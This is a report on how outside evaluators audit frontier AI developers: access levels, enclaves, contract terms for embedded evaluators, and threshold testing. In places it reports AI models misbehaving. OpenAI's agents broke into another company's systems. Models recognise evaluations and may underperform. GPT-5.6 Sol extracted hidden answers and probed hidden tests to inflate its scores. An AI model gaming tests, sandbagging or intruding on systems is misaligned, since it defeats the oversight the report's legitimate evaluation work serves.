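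The evidence for these dangers is weaker than the ratings suggest. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical, and most of their examples come from outside third-party evaluation. The closest example is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. That is a good reason not to send copies of a model to outsiders, but a much weaker reason to stop them from working with the model on the developer's own machines.

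### On-site rooms and remote tools

The simplest compromise is for the auditor to work in a secure room at the company, on its computers, and take no files away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions that the information could improperly influence.

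Alternatively, the auditor can send a program that runs on the weights and returns only its results. She might first develop it on a mock model that she can fully inspect. This approach lets her use most of the techniques that need access to the model's internals. However, some results that look harmless would let her reconstruct the weights, so someone has to review her requests and settle disputes about them.

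Testing a model in a secure room or through remote tools protects the developer's secrets, but it does not prove that the tested model is the one on sale. The developer may also be able to watch the tests and learn the questions, which would make those questions unreliable in later tests.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run an audit in which neither side shows the other its secrets:

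1. The enclave starts from published software. The chip computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and the fingerprint, so both know what is running.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in her encrypted questions and marking program.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
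5. The chip signs a statement linking that result to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking program, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

A customer can later ask an enclave for proof that the model answering her is the one with that result.

The signed statement proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was good or that the testers drew out the model's full ability. An auditor who sees only an overall score also cannot investigate strange answers. Enclaves are therefore better suited to verifying a reported score than to open-ended evaluation.

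Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. Running the audit on enclaves from several makers lets people choose which result to believe, but it also gives thieves more places to attack, and they need to break only one enclave to steal the weights.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, so a 1,000-token answer would take nine minutes instead of five seconds. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics chips to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full one. An auditor checking a capability threshold would therefore be certifying a weaker model than the one on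 sale, and could miss that the one on sale crosses the threshold.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tested enclaves on graphics chips with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces related research, published with the security company Irregular, on protecting model weights and users' data. That work could make developers more willing to use enclaves, but keeping data secret does not by itself verify a safety claim.

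### Proof that a given model produced an answer

An auditor may test one model while customers get another, because of deceit or an ordinary update. Provable inference is meant to address this by providing evidence that a particular set of weights produced a given answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) is a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting it held in May with the Center for AI Safety. It reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype, and it describes proving which version of a model is running as achievable with current methods.

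Enclaves are one option, but most current versions cannot practically handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. They also give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, and the company under audit often controls the building that houses it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm mathematically that a calculation was correct, without seeing the weights or trusting the chip. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. Researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and according to the workshop summary, real-time proofs for the most advanced models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

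Methods that need less computation rely on less secure assumptions. An auditor can rerun a sample of logged prompts on the declared weights and compare the answers. The comparison is difficult because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The auditor also cannot sample prompts that the company never logged. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) includes a method in which two competing servers run the same calculation. If their answers differ, a checker can identify the correct one in a number of rounds that grows only slowly with the size of the calculation. This method works only if the two servers do not collude.

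All these methods establish which model gave an answer, but not whether that model is dangerous, whether the filters around it worked, or whether the company has another model it never declared. Researchers are studying sensors that could detect hidden activity by measuring a data centre's power use from outside. The readings are coarse, but they do not depend on accurate reports from the company's own chips.

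### The least access that would settle a claim

The table matches some common claims with the least access needed to settle them. It is based on the limits described above and on Brundage and colleagues' levels, since no accepted standard yet covers these choices. Where the stakes are severe, a wrong answer could contribute to mass casualties.

| Claim | Stakes | Least access that would settle it | Level |
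|---|---|---|---|
| "We reported our test score accurately." | Low, such as a minor update | The same version through an API, with the developer's prompts and marking scheme | AAL-1 |
| "We cannot rule out a crossing." | Any, if the developer applies the stricter safeguards | The developer's test results, without access to the model | AAL-1 |
| "The model is below the threshold." | Moderate, with results far below it | Several weeks with a version without safeguards, including its chain of thought | AAL-1, plus a version that does not refuse |
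| "The model is below the threshold." | Severe, with results close to it | A version without safeguards, fine-tuning, evaluation logs, samples of training records, and interviews | AAL-2, if readers accept that the company is not deceiving the auditor |
| "Our filters run on every route to the model." | Severe | System settings and logs for each route, interviews with engineers, and trial requests as a customer | AAL-2 |
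| "Our filters are good enough." | Severe | A customer account to refute it; months of attacks, with each filter switched on and off, to support it | AAL-2 |
| "The model on sale is the one the auditor tested." | Severe | A statistical comparison of the two models' answers now; provable inference once it works at full scale | AAL-2 |
| "We have no undeclared model that is more dangerous." | Severe | Full accounts of computing power and authority to inspect any system | AAL-3, not yet feasible |
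| "We are keeping an agreement that we have strong reasons to break." | Extreme, such as a treaty between rival states | Tamper-evident hardware, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | AAL-4, not yet feasible |

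## Agreeing terms with the developer

An auditor who knows what access she needs still has to get the developer to agree to it, and their contract affects how much her findings can be trusted. Suppose she reports finding no period when the company ran without its filters. That is good evidence if she could question any engineer and publish whatever she learned, but much weaker if the company picked the engineers and could have removed a paragraph about two weeks when the filters were off.

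The agreements that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 and OpenAI on 16 November show what terms developers will accept. In September the companies' chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to some or most of its internal systems. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that promises outside review. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as its talks went on.

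### What the contract has to settle

The scope lists the models, periods and questions that the auditor may examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for a wide scope, citing an incident that summer when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model, which testing the model alone will not reveal. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound. A contract for checking a safety policy should name the threshold determination and the required safeguards, include models that only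 the company's staff use, and specify what happens if the evidence raises questions outside the agreed scope.

The contract needs a separate clause on access to staff. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, its non-public evidence came from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The clause has to specify who picks the employees, whether a manager may sit in, and whether the auditor may publish what they say.

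A developer that controls the schedule can weaken a review without refusing any request. It can start the review after the model's release, or spend so long reading the draft that a newer model has replaced the one reviewed. Charnock and colleagues also warn that short reviews are less rigorous. The contract should therefore set a start date, a minimum duration for the review and a publication deadline.

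Developers want to redact, or remove, passages before publication for much the same reasons that they limit access. But information that a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be evidence of a model's risks, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. The computing power used for a training run is an example. The contract can reduce this problem by listing the permitted categories of redaction in advance, so that the company cannot add one after reading an unwelcome finding. Even then, redactions make a report less informative, and Anthropic's have already limited the detail in one of METR's assessments, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

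The right to publish matters more as the number of reviewers grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a serious fault engages four reviewers, each with an independent 30% chance of missing it. If all four publish, the chance that every report is clean is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If the company can block any report it dislikes, the chance that it has at least one clean report to publish is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A reader who sees one clean report learns very little without knowing how many others the company commissioned.

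An auditor also needs the right to say what she could not check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report, is a good model. It notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other collaborations, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Apollo calls permission to make such statements "meta-transparency" rights. Granting these rights poses little risk to a developer's secrets and lets readers discount a conclusion by roughly the right amount.

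Finally, the contract should state who pays and what other business the evaluator has with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is building a system in which evaluators can earn more access and freedom. In the first tier, they carry out narrow investigations with the access Anthropic chooses to give them, and they need its approval to publish. In the second tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may make redactions, which they may publicly challenge. The third tier adds access like an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that new partners start with less access while Anthropic finds out whether they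 can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The six are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about architecture details leaking but will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when a question requires them.

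Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Press accounts describe these restrictions differently. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives customer data, privileged information and architecture as examples of what Anthropic may have removed, whereas Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the same three as things employees may not share with METR. This difference affects whether METR can dispute an omission, since it can hardly do so if it never saw the information.

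SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. The specialists whose expertise is most relevant to the company's biological thresholds are therefore among the evaluators with the weakest right to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

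Accenture, a large consulting firm, will work mainly through Faculty, an AI business it bought in 2026. Faculty will evaluate and attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. For now it has more limited access and publication rights than METR. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

### OpenAI's four assessors

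OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that each assessor's access depends on its assignment.

Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to assess whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities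 within the limits of that run and the agreed access. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of any of these contracts. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs after its main training. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, which lets it screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They can ask for more access as they go, and will report what they requested and what OpenAI declined. They can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. But Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could report even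 a serious problem in one of those models to the committee but not to the public.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This looks like what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders help with a developer's internal work, and it gives little assurance about the developer's claims.

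| Agreement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, with tools like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Whatever Anthropic decides to give | Only with Anthropic's approval |
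| Anthropic and Accenture | Model evaluation, attack testing, alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's, at an early stage | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Covert subversion by models, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed models and records; approved employees | Two reports; redaction of confidential information, but not for being unfavourable |
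| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in one training run; later, monitoring | Saved versions, outputs and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce controls the text; redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |
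| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Researchers who analyse the models' internals | Some findings, as the work proceeds |

The four OpenAI assignments concern alignment and monitoring. None involves checking whether a model has reached High or Critical under the Preparedness Framework, so even four favourable reports would not help verify a threshold determination in biology or cybersecurity.

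### The dispute over employee-like access

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, gives the main objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors. But he noted that OpenAI had presented it as meeting the White House accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge, which he took as a sign of retreat.

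OpenAI replied that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose for their importance to the safety claims being tested. It also pointed out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The documents support the critics' view of the present terms. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", and its title presents embedded evaluation as a future goal. OpenAI replied that the access is useful, which may well be true, but did not show that it resembles an employee's. Anthropic's agreement with METR also has exclusions, but it starts from the access that the company's own risk team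 has.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or only postponed it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not finalised the details. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, is less encouraging. It quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a weak source for such a serious complaint, and Apollo's own reports should settle the matter.

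### What employees can tell an evaluator

Auditors depend on employees because records mostly contain what somebody thought to record. An engineer may know that a monitor kept crashing, or that a manager stopped the elicitation a week early. She may also know which log, among millions, would prove it, and without her the auditor might never open it. Von Arx says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

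At OpenAI, Apollo may speak freely only to employees on a list that the company selects, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The list has legitimate uses, such as sparing busy teams and limiting confidential discussions to people who know what they may share. But it also means the company knows in advance which employees could have given Apollo a particular piece of information. An employee who isn't on the list can't discuss a complaint with Apollo without OpenAI learning that she wants to talk.

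A second rule, as Mowshowitz quotes the terms, bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for two weeks. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it finds. If it has no access to the logs, it must ask OpenAI to formally attest to the outage. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

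Attestation protects OpenAI and readers from gossip and honest misunderstanding. A company that signs a false statement also takes a larger risk than one whose engineer misspoke. However, asking OpenAI to attest to a claim may reveal which employee made it. The rule also helps least where the employee's word is the only evidence, for example about pressure to approve a release, because Apollo has no record to find and OpenAI has a strong reason not to sign.

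OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October has made these rules more sensitive. Two of them allege a link between the dismissals and outside evaluators, which OpenAI denies. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio. The former employees have since said they fear that OpenAI is retreating from its promise, and Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". Korbak's work with evaluators does not establish why he was dismissed. But even if OpenAI is right about its reasons, colleagues who suspect otherwise may say less to the next evaluator, and an approved list will not reassure them.

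### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which worries outside experts more than any single clause in the agreements. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, whether or not it is paid.

Accenture is the clearest case, because Anthropic pays it directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose far more than its evaluation fee if it wrote a harsh report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business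 with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

In its defence, Anthropic says that Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic also agrees that the funding is unsatisfactory. It would prefer pooled or government money, but neither exists yet.

Other evaluators have looser ties to developers. METR takes no payment for assessing risk and is funded by donations, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce is also working without pay in its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings would want to know about the offer.

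Refusing payment has not protected METR from criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

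The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily. Social ties are weaker evidence of bias than a fee would be, and METR has tried to limit the problem by separating its six evaluators from its other staff, so that even colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

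### Better terms and their costs

METR set out its approach on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It then promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

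Private interviews would let employees speak without a manager in the room, but they would also make it easier for confidential information to leak or for an aggrieved employee to mislead an evaluator unchallenged. An evaluator can reduce the second risk by looking for records that confirm each serious allegation and by giving the company a chance to reply. The evaluator can do this without naming the source, though in a small team the details may identify that person anyway.

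Prompt publication would stop a developer from suppressing a report. But if the report describes a way past a filter, publishing it before engineers fix the filter helps attackers. Delaying that passage for a short, fixed period would solve most of this problem, as long as the rest of the report appears on time.

A developer risks only some embarrassment by being open about the limits on an evaluator's work. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make reports easier to compare if other evaluators adopt it. This would record bad conditions but not improve them. Showing an unredacted report to a board committee helps a little more, because people with authority over the company then know everything the evaluator found, though the public still has to trust them to act.

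The remedies for conflicts of interest have greater drawbacks. The open letter's rule would exclude Accenture, and probably other large firms that use a developer's models and have enough staff to examine the developer, when qualified assessors are already scarce. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding, but audits at the higher assurance levels would require large donations. A pooled fund would separate an evaluator's income from any one developer's approval, but someone would have to decide how much each company pays and who receives the money. If the developers controlled those decisions together, the conflict would remain. Government funding would take these decisions away from the industry, but it would have to wait for a legislature to act and would depend on that legislature's politics.

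An evaluator can also refuse poor terms. The developer then cannot use the evaluator's name, but the public is left with only the company's account. According to EconoTimes, Apollo said before its pilot that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Going ahead is defensible if Apollo uses its right to explain what it could not assess, and puts that explanation beside the conclusion so that people who read only the conclusion will see it.

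## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Once an auditor has agreed terms, she can test the threshold determination itself. Suppose a developer has determined that its new model could not help an amateur break into a company's computer network. To check this, she has to:

1. fix the threat that the threshold stands for
2. choose proxy tests
3. set a pass mark
4. draw out the model's full ability
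5. run and score the tests
6. calculate the uncertainty
7. argue from the results back to the threshold

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set out much the same order for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to cause a given harm even without safeguards, which is called an inability argument.

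### Fixing the threat and choosing proxy tests

Even a threshold worded in general terms refers to certain people causing a particular harm. Goemans and colleagues describe each threat by its attacker, method and target. In their main example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They advise developers to test whether a model can help with at least the easiest threats, because one that cannot is unlikely to help with harder ones. Tests cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so developers would have to watch for new kinds after release.

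The usual failure at this step is to overlook a route to harm. An outside reviewer can check for this by listing the routes before reading the developer's list, then looking for any that require none of the tested abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) applies a similar check to Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that, to cause such harm, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage was an accident, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that someone with the right access can do enormous damage without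 being good at hiding.

For hacking, the auditor's proxy tests are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark, but each tests only one skill. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack that Anterola and colleagues cite, and estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished it. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence of a threat to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, but AISI does not extend this conclusion to well-defended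 networks.

When a proxy test misleads, it has often measured something other than the ability it stands for. An auditor can usually detect this by looking at where the model got stuck. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerned the computers that run industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. An auditor who saw only the score might have concluded, with little evidence, that the model lacked this ability.

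A developer that wants a reassuring result may also, perhaps without noticing, favour tasks its model does badly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a checklist of doubts about inability arguments. In the paper's example, a team notices that its first choice of task was particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

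### Setting the pass mark

To interpret a model's score, an auditor needs to know how people do on the same tasks. Suppose amateurs solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks and trained apprentices solve 40%. Under Goemans and colleagues' scheme, the developer can claim that the model gives amateurs no dangerous help only if amateurs using it score below the apprentices' 40%.

The usual mistake is to set the threshold score after seeing the model's result. An auditor should be suspicious if the developer has no dated record of the threshold score, or if it lies just above the model's result. The auditor should also ask how the human completion times were obtained. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its narrower set of hacking tests and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, which could be too high or too low.

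A pass mark also stops being useful when models score close to 100%, a problem known as saturation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in that set on every attempt. Each would take a human expert at least eight hours. A perfect score shows that the model can do the tasks, but not how much more it can do. The developer may fairly reply that the test was always far easier than the real threat, but it then needs a harder test to provide evidence that the model is below the threshold.

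### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation is mostly trial and error. The evaluator gives the model tools and software that lets it work through many steps, and may also train it further on examples. She tests the model on practice tasks, reads the transcripts, fixes the trivial failures, and tries again. Goemans and colleagues recommend that she continue until those failures disappear and more work brings little improvement. A modest effort may be enough if the threat is an amateur, but she should use every method known to work if it is a government.

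Evaluators testing whether a model has crossed a threshold usually fail by stopping too soon. One sign of this is that scores are still rising when the budget runs out. AISI allowed each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Its success rate of three in ten therefore probably underestimates what an attacker with more money could achieve.

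AISI limited its narrower tests to 2.5 million tokens per task and used simple supporting software so that it could compare models over several years. It acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. The figures are useful for following a trend, but a developer would be misusing them if it quoted them to show that its model was below a threshold.

Even a thorough evaluator may lack something the attacker has. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a government that could train the model on its private collection of software vulnerabilities. They suggest setting the pass mark lower to allow for this, so that a somewhat better-equipped attacker would still not pose a real danger.

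A model may also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some advanced models can recognise tests and change their behaviour accordingly. It cites Apollo Research's conclusion that its tests of a Claude model could not reliably show whether the model was aligned, because the model so often mentioned that it might be being evaluated. That finding concerned alignment, but the same problem would affect a capability test if a model deliberately underperformed.

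In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could hide an ability during testing. Evaluators can no longer assume this. Further training on correct solutions should usually expose a hidden ability, although it can fail if the examples do not suit the model. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers must narrow their safety claims once there is evidence that a model behaves differently in tests and in use, whatever the cause. For a capability threshold, a developer would then claim only that the model failed certain tests under certain conditions, rather than that it cannot do the task.

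### Running and scoring the tests

Verification starts with checking which version of the model the evaluator is running. After its April report, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. An auditor who had used the April results to argue that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower would have been wrong within weeks about the newer version, which had the same name.

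The rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes luck less likely. The auditor should confirm that the weights she tested are the ones on sale and ask what the developer changed between the two versions.

The scoring rule can affect the result even more than the version. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested it on software tasks and expressed the result as a 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

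| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding an answer that would not exist in real work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

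Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure, 11.3 hours, is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, so someone who read only that figure would have thought the model unremarkable. An evaluator should therefore choose the scoring rule before the run, then recalculate the result under the alternatives. If the choice of rule changes whether the model crosses the threshold, the test is inconclusive. The evaluator also has to read the transcripts, because undetected cheating will count as success under every rule.

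### Calculating the uncertainty

Suppose the model fails at all 50 attempts at a simulated attack. By the zero-failure formula from functional safety, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8% per attempt. That sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate were 5.8%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰⁰ = 99.75%

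So 50 failures in a row are compatible both with a model that would never succeed and with one that would almost certainly succeed for a persistent attacker. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the evaluator would have to show that the success rate is no more than about 0.05% per attempt, which would take about 5,800 failures in a row. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could require more than 500 billion tokens for a single task.

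Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. This is too wide to rank the model against a similar one. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for instance, AISI's May figure is also three in ten, while Anterola and colleagues report two, and a difference of one success means almost nothing. But the interval is narrow enough to judge whether the model can complete the attack. Even at a 7% success rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 99.9% of the time.

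The usual mistake is to report the number of successes without a confidence interval, and so to describe a model that succeeded in 0 of 50 attempts as unable to do the task. A subtler mistake is to treat repeated attempts at one task as evidence about many tasks. A model that lacks one technique the task requires will fail all 50 times, but may succeed on its first attempt against a network that doesn't require that technique. If a model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, the number of different tasks matters more than the number of attempts. AISI acknowledges this weakness in its estimates for longer tasks, which depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

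### Arguing from the proxy to the threshold

Even a careful test of a proxy may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting by 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help novices in an actual laboratory.

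Researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together simulate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

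The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The written tests were a poor guide to whether the models would make novices competent in the laboratory.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their success rate. Participants with the models also tended to get further, and were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. The pooled analysis was not part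 of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure would have been with more successes.

Whether these results put the models below a threshold depends on whether the threshold is defined by the absolute or the relative increase in success. A standard calculation from the counts for the three core tasks gives an interval for the models' effect on the success rate that runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7. This would rule out a ten-point rise, the illustrative figure used earlier for OpenAI's High threshold, but not a doubling, because the interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

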